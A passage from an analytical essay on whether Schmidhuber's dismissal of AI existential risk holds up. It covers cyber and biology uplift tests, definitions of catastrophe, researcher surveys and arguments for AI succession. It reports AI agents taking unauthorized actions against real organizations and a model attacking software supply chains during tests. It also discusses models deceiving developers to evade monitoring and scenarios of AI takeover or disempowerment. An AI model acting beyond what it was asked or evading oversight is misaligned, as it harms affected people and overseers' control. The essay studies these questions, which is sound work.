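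Budgets provide only a rough check. For 2025 the US Department of Defense requested $143 billion for research and development, including $1.8 billion for AI, according to RBC-Ukraine. AI made up about 1.3% of that request, but Schmidhuber's 5% is the military's share of all AI research. The $1.8 billion would be 5% if total spending on AI research were $36 billion. Large technology companies together spend far more than that on AI, though much of it goes on data centres.

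By this measure 5% could even be too high. But the $1.8 billion leaves out other countries, secret programmes and AI work funded through other budgets, such as the one for a new aircraft. It also includes military AI unrelated to weapons, such as software for ordering spare parts. The budget therefore can't show whether his estimate is right.

Research is also hard to sort by purpose, because the same method can serve several. Schmidhuber's team won a contest in 2012 with a neural network that found dangerous cells in images of breast tissue. Armies use the same general technique, pattern recognition, to find tanks. A researcher who improves it for hospitals belongs to the 95%, but armies can use her published results too. Geoffrey Hinton says the atomic bomb, unlike AI, "was only good for one thing".

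Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of harm. Suppose there are 1,000 research projects, of which 950 aim to help people and save 1,000 lives each. Of the 50 weapons projects, 49 fail and one produces a weapon that kills 10 million people. The peaceful projects save 950,000 lives, less than a tenth of the number the weapon kills. If nobody used the weapon, the weapons projects would kill no one but would still make up 5% of the research.

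Only a small fraction of twentieth-century physicists worked on the hydrogen bomb, yet Schmidhuber considers it the worst danger people face. Sorting the physics projects of the 1950s into peaceful and military would not have shown how much danger people faced.

### What AI can already do for attackers

Two recent tests give some idea of how much AI might help people who want to do harm. AI did extremely well in the one involving computer networks. In the other, it gave beginners little or no help with laboratory biology.

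The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the network test on 1 December 2026. It had built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI told the models only to take control of the company's research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

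Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it could finish. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Progress has been very fast. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network in April, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had not expected any public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026.

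The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models better starting access than the testers intended. Nobody was defending the network, which had no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organizations unaided.

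Safeguards on the public versions should stop many attackers for now, but that protection may not last. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to reach the same level during 2027.

The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without human guidance, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

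| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Participants with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The AIs often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use.

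The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The British government reached a more worrying conclusion in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Both findings could be true if AI helps with some procedures but rarely gets a beginner through the whole sequence. Newer models may also help more than those of mid-2025.

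The main concern is the few people who are able and willing to make a dangerous virus, rather than the average beginner. If there were ten such people in the world, an AI that made success 1.4 times as likely might raise the number to 14. Four more attackers could matter a great deal, but a trial with 153 volunteers could easily miss such an effect.

### Whether the same tools protect people

Schmidhuber told the Guardian that bad actors can use the tools that now improve lives, "but they can also be used against the bad actors". He sees this as a very old pattern in which each side that adopts a new weapon, from rocks to rockets, soon faces enemies who have it too.

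Computer security gives him good evidence. A preview version of Claude Mythos helped identify 271 flaws in the web browser Firefox, according to wired-gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). Once Firefox's developers know about a flaw, they can fix it for every user. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the British government is also trying out advanced models to defend its own networks.

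The defenders still have to act in time. Haigh advises organizations to install repairs within hours on any system that has to stay connected to the internet, and to disconnect old systems that they can neither repair nor monitor. A large software company may be able to do this, but attackers can choose a target that may not, such as a small hospital with one technician and a twenty-year-old scanner.

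Defence is even harder in biology. An attacker needs to make a virus only once. An AI might design a vaccine just as quickly, but people would then have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade the public to take them.

Hydrogen bombs don't fit the pattern, because owning one doesn't stop someone else's from landing. It can only deter an attack, and deterrence works on governments that have cities to lose and can't hide where a missile came from. A small group with an AI-designed virus might have no territory to threaten, and its victims might never learn who was responsible.

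### Whether anyone can stop the arms race

Schmidhuber said in the Guardian that "You cannot stop it", referring to AI development, because countries with different goals will not all join a moratorium. Events in September 2026 support him. Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within an hour. The next day a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down, and he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

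But the history of nuclear weapons, his favourite comparison, suggests that governments can at least limit an arms race. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s and has about 12,500 now. American and Soviet leaders began the cuts while they still regarded each other as enemies. The success is partial, because the remaining warheads are enough to cause the famine that Xia and colleagues describe, and Washington and Moscow have let important treaties lapse.

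AI would be harder to limit. Inspectors can count missiles, but anyone who has a model's file can copy it, and a drone looks the same whether a pilot or a program steers it. The data centres that train the largest models are easier to find because they are huge and use a lot of electricity. Governments might therefore restrict the most powerful AIs even if they could do little about AI in cheap drones. Schmidhuber would then be largely right about drones, but not about the superintelligence he forecasts.

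### What his ranking leaves open

Schmidhuber usually limits the comparison to the present. He told Jazzyear in 2024 that AI "currently" poses no new existential threats, and told the Guardian that he was more worried about nuclear bombs than about "the new little dangers of AI that we see now".

Even if all of this is true, AI could still be a serious danger later. In 1938 a military adviser could correctly have ranked poison gas as a far greater danger than atomic weapons, which did not yet exist. Seven years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the ranking would have been no use to anyone planning for 1945.

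Misuse and loss of control can both be real dangers, so the first is not evidence against the second. Some of the same abilities would contribute to both. An AI that can break into a protected network for a criminal could also do so for its own purposes, as in Bengio's example of an AI that copies itself across the internet.

AISI has seen signs of both problems. It reports that during a routine test of hacking skills, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In separate simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains (tampering with programs that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These AIs were not trying to escape human control permanently, but they went beyond what people had asked of them. Schmidhuber's account of humans using AI against one another leaves out this kind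 of behavior.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

There is still a reasonable case for his priorities. Ministers have limited time, and hydrogen bombs are ready to launch now. Drones and mistaken air strikes are already killing people, whereas extinction by AI may never happen. Even sincere warnings about extinction could lead to more deaths if they took time and money away from those problems.

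Other critics have made a similar complaint with different victims in mind. *Big bang, low bar* says that a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and that it called such talk fearmongering.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this complaint with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how serious they would be.

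The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This hinted at distraction, but fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

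This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about ministers and research funders, who must divide fixed amounts of time and money. Hoes and Gilardi also did not ask whether reading about AI makes people worry less about nuclear war, the danger that Schmidhuber most wants them to remember.

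## Which of the six outcomes count as a catastrophe

By the best-known definition, a nuclear war that killed five billion people might not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. The death of every human might not be one either, if AIs carried on and built something wonderful. Whether Schmidhuber is right that fears of AI are misplaced depends partly on what people fear, which philosophers, AI researchers and lawmakers have defined in very different ways.

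### Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its usual meaning. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, with an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk*, replaces annihilation with "premature extinction" and potential with "potential for desirable future development".

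A superintelligence would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Some people would say it wasn't alive, but Bostrom evidently means to include whatever comes after humans, since he describes a global risk as one that affects humankind "and our successors". If AIs spread through the galaxy, Earth-originating intelligent life would be more widespread than ever, even with no humans left.

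Bostrom would not approve of every future full of AIs, because the AIs could waste their potential. He divides existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", humans survive but never develop into anything greater. In a "shriek", a more advanced civilization appears but achieves only a tiny part of what would be desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilization slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value.

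Bostrom's examples don't always fit his definition. One of his "bangs" is a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. The superintelligence would survive, so Earth-originating intelligent life would not literally have died out. In the same paper, Bostrom also writes that an existential risk is one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled". IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that this phrase concerns *Homo sapiens*, whereas the formal definition could cover many other kinds of being. The difference hardly matters for an asteroid, which would probably leave no AIs either, but it can change whether Schmidhuber's forecast counts as a catastrophe.

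The word "desirable" raises a similar problem. Bostrom notes that if it means desirable especially for people alive today, even a smooth eighty-year transition to a more advanced civilization would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by the end. He leaves open whether to read it that way.

### Ord, Carlsmith and the statement on extinction

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents people create, although his definition sounds more protective of humans than Bostrom's. A moral agent can recognize that something is wrong and refrain from doing it for that reason. An AI that cared only about acquiring more computers would not qualify, however clever it was. AIs that responded to moral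 arguments might inherit humanity's potential instead of destroying it.

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the connection with human power explicit in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that "drastically reduces the value of the trajectories along which human civilization could realistically go". He then estimated the chance of one by 2070 in six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

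1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that plan and act strategically (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these AIs seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. They permanently disempower roughly all of humanity (40%).
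6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He puts the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe at 95%, rather than treating it as one by definition. Someone who shared Schmidhuber's enthusiasm for AI successors could accept the first five figures and dispute only the last. If she lowered it to 10%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from his original estimate of about 5% to 0.5%, though she would still think an AI takeover as likely as Carlsmith did.

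The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 mentions only "the risk of extinction", not a future in which people survive without power, although some signatories worry about that too. Extinction can also be ambiguous. If everyone uploaded their minds, as in Schmidhuber's thought experiment, whether humanity had died out would depend on whether the uploads still counted as human or as human descendants.

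### What counts under the state laws

California and New York have defined catastrophic risk in law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The definitions in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are almost identical. Both concern a foreseeable risk that a developer's advanced AI model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

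- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft of the California bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Fifty people are about one in every 160 million people alive, so a disaster can count as catastrophic under these laws but be far too small to meet any of the philosophers' definitions.

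Peaceful disempowerment, however, never reaches the threshold. A gradual handover of government to AIs might involve no injuries, property damage or single incident. Even if people later starved because they could no longer afford food, their deaths would be hard to attribute to one incident.

The New York law does cover some early signs of losing control. Developers must tell the state within 72 hours if a model deceives them to get around their monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries or property damage. It also doesn't cover robot factories in the asteroid belt, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State.

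Legislators had good reasons to keep the definition narrow. They wanted companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a court can count deaths or add up repair costs more easily than it can decide whether a company has reduced humanity's long-term potential. The laws are therefore poor evidence that legislators consider disempowerment harmless.

### The six outcomes compared

The table applies these definitions to the six outcomes. It assumes that humans survive wherever Schmidhuber says they will, although his arguments for their survival often have gaps.

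| Outcome | Bostrom | Ord | Carlsmith | 2023 statement | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs leave Earth for space | No, if the AIs' future is desirable | No, if the AIs are moral agents with good prospects | Perhaps | No | No |
| AIs ignore humans | No, if the AIs' future is desirable | No, if the AIs are moral agents with good prospects | Very probably | No | Only if a listed act does enough harm |
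| AIs protect humans in order to study them | No, if the AIs' future is desirable | No, if the AIs are moral agents with good prospects | Very probably | No | No, if nobody is hurt |
| Humans live well without power | No, if the AIs' future is desirable | No, if the AIs are moral agents with good prospects | Very probably, unless people chose it | No | No |
| AIs with different goals compete | Yes, if competition destroys what is valuable | Yes, if competition destroys what is valuable | Very probably | Only if no humans survive | Only if a listed act does enough harm |
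| Humans harm each other with AI weapons | Only if civilization never recovers | Only if civilization never recovers | Only if civilization never recovers | Only if no humans survive | Sometimes |

Bostrom's answer is the same for the first four outcomes because they differ mainly in what happens to humans. If AIs fill a galaxy, eight billion people on one planet are a tiny part of Earth-originating intelligent life, and most of its potential lies with the AIs, whether they study humans, ignore them or keep them in comfort.

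Carlsmith's column has only "Perhaps" for the first outcome because people who still governed Earth would not clearly be disempowered. But if most of what human civilization could have achieved was in space, and AIs had already taken it, civilization's prospects would be worth far less. Carlsmith's 95% applies to unintended disempowerment, so the case of a society that knowingly voted to hand over power would need a separate argument.

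Competition between AIs looks worse by Bostrom's definition than the earlier outcomes. One of his "whimpers" is a race to colonize space in which the winners use all their resources to launch more probes. This closely resembles Schmidhuber's trillions of self-copying factories. If competition left only machines that made more machines, the galaxy might be full of intelligence but contain nothing anyone would call desirable.

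AI weapons, by contrast, could easily cause a catastrophe in the legal sense, for example if a model helped a terrorist make a virus that killed a hundred people, but humanity would recover from most such attacks. Bostrom classes even a decade of worldwide Nazi-style rule as endurable, and says a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk. He does count all-out nuclear war as one, because nobody can be sure that civilization would recover.

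The laws also don't cover many military uses of AI. The New York act excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An ordinary air strike that a human has properly reviewed isn't one of the listed acts, no matter how many people it kills.

The definitions differ most on a future that Schmidhuber has not ruled out. Suppose that people have fewer and fewer children, and the last human dies peacefully of old age in 2300, while trillions of AIs lead happy and varied lives across the galaxy. This may not be a catastrophe under Bostrom's formal definition, and could even be one of the better futures. Whether it is one under Ord's definition depends on whether the AIs are moral agents. It is plainly the extinction that the 2023 statement warned about. If a catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control, it happened when people could no longer change course, perhaps two centuries before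 the last death. Under the California and New York laws, no catastrophe ever occurs, because those laws cover only incidents, and dying of old age is not one.

### How the question changes the estimate

Experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe can depend heavily on how it is defined. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about AI disasters of two sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median chance of a catastrophe by 2050 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Peaceful disempowerment would not count as either kind of disaster.

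Small changes in wording can also affect estimates of AI risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of some rare events as examples.

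Grace and colleagues found a large framing effect in their own survey of AI researchers. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group answered a similar question about every occupation, and their forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how respondents understood the questions.

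### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

That survey is the source of the often repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues ran it between 5 and 24 October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, and published the journal version two years later. They wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. 2,778 took part, and they reported a response rate of 15%.

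Each participant received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also estimated how likely AI that could do every task better than humans was to have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
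| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities.

The 10% median is odd because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause human extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high, and Grace and colleagues had obtained the same two medians in 2022. Different people answered each question, and many probably chose round numbers. Naming a cause may also have made the disaster easier to imagine.

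Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic objection, that asking about extinction this way encourages people to take the idea seriously. In *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey against the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to answer. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Among participants who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines, the median was still 5%.

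These replies make it unlikely that a small group of campaigners produced the result, but they don't establish that the figure is accurate. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates, and AI researchers have no special training in predicting how societies will respond to a technology.

The figures are also becoming dated. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, although the medians for extinction or disempowerment did not change. Grace wrote in October 2025 that she had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were coming soon, but none appear to have come out by early December 2026.

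A smaller survey at a public event at Harvard used a reworded version of the first question and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend a discussion of AI risk are likely to be unusually worried about it. Because of this and the changes to the question, the result is weak evidence of how AI researchers' opinions have changed since 2023.

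### What a joint question cannot show

A question that combines extinction with disempowerment is especially unhelpful for judging Schmidhuber, because he dismisses extinction but predicts something like disempowerment. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and no chance that people will survive without power. Another thinks extinction is impossible but sees a 5% chance that AIs will rule over miserable humans forever. Both would answer 5%, despite disagreeing about which outcome is possible.

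Now suppose a third researcher shares Schmidhuber's view of the future. She gives a 90% chance to a world in which AIs make all the important decisions and people live pleasantly, and a 1% chance to extinction. Her answer depends on how she interprets the word "similarly". She will write 91% if she thinks a pleasant life without power is as severe as extinction and 1% if she doesn't, even though she expects the same future either way.

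The share due to disempowerment also can't be found by subtraction. The journal version of the survey cites the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which AI experts gave extinction alone a median probability of 3% by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. Subtracting the experts' 3% from the survey's 5% leaves 2%, but this isn't a reliable estimate for disempowerment because different people answered, the periods differed slightly, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median estimate for disempowerment.

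In separate survey questions, researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These included automation that leaves most people economically powerless, and AIs with the wrong goals that reduce the role of humans in making decisions. More than 30% thought each of these deserved substantial or extreme concern. But a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers don't show which. A better survey would have separate questions about the probability that all humans die, that they survive in misery without power, and that they survive comfortably without it.

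### What it would mean to call the warnings overblown

Someone who calls a warning overblown thinks the danger is less likely, or less bad, than the people giving the warning claim. To dismiss warnings of extinction, Schmidhuber needs to show that people will probably survive. He tries to show this with his arguments about space, ants and curiosity, though they may have weaknesses.

Whether humans survive doesn't determine whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Schmidhuber could be wrong about human safety and still be right that no catastrophe will occur, as long as the AIs have a desirable future. But he would then need evidence about what the AIs' lives would be like and what they would value, and the number of frogs still alive isn't evidence of either. Ord's definition would also require him to show that the AIs could act morally.

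The legal definition is much harder to dismiss, because a single cyberattack or engineered virus could meet it. Schmidhuber accepts that people will misuse AI. He could reasonably argue that such disasters are small compared with a nuclear war, but not that they are too unlikely to worry about.

Schmidhuber can hardly call it improbable that humans will permanently lose power, since he has predicted something close to it for decades. To dismiss warnings about that outcome, he would have to argue that it isn't so bad.

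## Whether losing power without dying out is a loss

Schmidhuber has argued, briefly, that it is not so bad. In his 2017 interview with Deutsche Telekom, he said that once machines were much cleverer than people, "we will no longer occupy the summit of creation", and he doubted that people should want to be there anyway. He thought they should be delighted to take part in a process that leads the universe to a higher level of complexity. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

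1. The universe is becoming more complex, and AIs are the next great step.
2. People should be glad to help bring that step about.
3. So they have no reason to regret losing their place at the top.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because parents can be proud of helping their daughter become a surgeon and still object when she takes over their bank account. The first premise also supports his argument only if complexity is good, and often it isn't. Few people would say the world was better in 1944 than in 1934, though its armies, factories and codes were far more complex.

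Schmidhuber also found it wonderful that AIs could colonize the Milky Way, which humans could never do. Even if that is a reason to welcome AIs, it doesn't mean people should stop governing Earth, because AIs could colonize the galaxy while people continued to govern here.

### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton has made a fuller case. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In July 2023 he recorded a talk for a conference in Shanghai about AI succession, meaning that AIs replace humans as the beings that direct the future. He argued that people should prepare for it but not fear it. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the argument in four steps:

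1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AIs, or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but the first and last are weaker than they look. In 1987 countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government or a shared view of how to run the world. AI is far more profitable than those chemicals, so restraint would be harder, but the lack of a world government doesn't make it impossible. The fourth step is that the most intelligent will gain power, but the physicists who built the atomic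 bomb worked for politicians who knew much less physics. A superintelligence would have a much larger advantage, but power also depends on who owns the machines and who can switch them off.

The conclusion is also broader than it sounds. If people with enhanced brains directed the future, humans or their descendants might still be in charge.

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, so he didn't treat its being inevitable as a reason to think it good. He was less careful in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, which describes AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach and concludes that people should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". That conclusion also requires the premise that the next step in the universe's development will be a good one. Astronomers expect the last stars to burn out eventually, which will also be a big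 step, but people don't have to welcome it.

His reason for pride is that AIs begin an age of design. He told Patel that people, animals and plants can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand an artificial intelligence and can change it as they like. This doesn't describe today's AIs very well, because engineers train a neural network and then struggle to explain what it has learned. Patel was worried about giving power to "entities we don't fully understand".

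Sutton has a better argument about conflict. He thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because other people want something else and will fight over it. He advises people to concentrate on their families and their own goals, which they can control. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation" to a common purpose. In a 2023 discussion in Toronto, he extended this tolerance to machines, arguing that granting advanced AIs autonomy may be desirable, and even necessary, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. This is a good argument against letting one group plan everyone's long-term future. But a superintelligence could also impose its own plan on everybody, and letting it do so would not avoid the problem.

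Near the end of the interview, Sutton proposed that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his four steps, because people's agreement makes no difference if succession will happen whatever they choose, and nobody can accept it on humanity's behalf if nobody speaks for humanity.

### Page's charge of speciesism

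Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly thinks that people who resist succession are prejudiced. The physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party in California in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk kept asking how he could be sure that it would not destroy everything people care about, and Page called him a "speciesist". Musk has told the story too, but Page does not seem to have published his own version, so his reasoning needs some reconstruction:

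1. It is wrong to give a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.
2. People who want humans to stay in charge give AIs' interests less weight merely because AIs are not human.
3. So it is wrong to want humans to stay in charge.

The first premise is respectable. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in the 1970s by arguing that an animal's pain matters as much as equal pain in a person. But the second premise is false of Musk, who was asking what the AIs might do. A woman can refuse to give a stranger her house keys without thinking that the stranger's pain matters less than hers. Weighing interests equally also means counting those of the eight billion people who already exist, and a machine that feels and wants nothing has no interests to count.

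Some people go further than Page. Qureshi (2026), in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, quotes Sun's account of a man she met at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more. Sun did not think most people in the field agreed. His view replaces a ranking by species with one by intelligence, so it isn't really opposed to speciesism. By that ranking, clever people would also deserve the future more than everyone else.

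Dean Ball, who is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, takes the opposite side and calls his view "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that people built civilization, which justifies their continued control of it even if AIs join the conversation. Having built something is a good reason to have a say in it, but a weaker reason to rule newcomers forever. For example, the descendants of a town's founders don't get extra votes.

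The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales suggests in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that if AIs with moral status already lived among people and greatly outnumbered them, it might be just for the AIs to have more influence. But that doesn't mean people should want this outcome when they are still deciding whether to create such AIs. Similarly, a couple would owe a fifth child as much as their other four, but they may still decide to stop at four.

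### What the people alive would lose

The case that disempowerment is a loss starts from the people who would undergo it:

1. People have good reason to want to govern themselves, to be secure against later harm, and to have a say in changes to their lives.
2. Permanent disempowerment takes all of this away.
3. So it is a loss to them, unless they get something at least as valuable in return.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment, and a comfortable humanity without power would suffer only some of them:

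| Bales's term | What people lose | Would a comfortable humanity lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | Yes, if AIs could coerce people and answered to nobody |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good daily life | No |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the course of civilization | Yes |

Not all power over other people is domination. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this, and the coach uses the power for their benefit. They can also leave the team, whereas people under AI rule could not leave.

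Some philosophers hold that power can dominate people even if nobody uses it. A slave with a kind master may eat well and never feel the whip, but he depends on the master's mood. Bales cites Robert Sparrow's argument that even a friendly AI would still be a master. This makes security more than a matter of how the AIs behave today, because people without power have no protection if the AIs change. (How comfort could erode in practice is a separate question.)

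Bales mostly leaves open how bad disempowerment would be, and he is sceptical that AIs will seize power. He considers a future in which humans keep Earth while AIs build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy, much as Schmidhuber predicts. Humans would be disenfranchised, since they would have no say in the broadest course of events, but they could still run a flourishing society. Bales isn't sure this counts as disempowerment. He thinks it depends partly on whether the AIs build something morally desirable, and on whether people are morally obliged to put vast resources to good use. On this view, people who still controlled Earth would have lost much less than people who only lived comfortably on it.

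One could challenge the argument's first premise, because people often give up control gladly. A patient lets a surgeon operate while she is unconscious, for example, though she chooses the surgeon, knows what the operation is for, and wakes up afterwards.

People might also lose some of their moral agency. In *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency*, which first appeared in 2017, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes moral agents, who take responsibility and act on their judgement, from moral patients, who are helped or harmed by what others do. Everyone is both, but Danaher fears that as machines do more, people will become mainly patients, who enjoy the benefits but do less and less for themselves or one another. A man whose machines choose his meals, settle his quarrels and look after his sick father may have an easier life than his grandparents, but he has fewer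 occasions to be brave, fair or kind.

People could avoid this without controlling history. They could still raise children, keep promises and visit the sick, and Schmidhuber's "luxury jobs" would involve a lot of contact with other people. Danaher gave a similar answer in his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*, which defends a future where people who no longer have to work develop their abilities in games and other freely chosen pursuits. His worry is therefore strongest where machines take over people's private lives as well as their governments.

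### Whether most people have any power to lose

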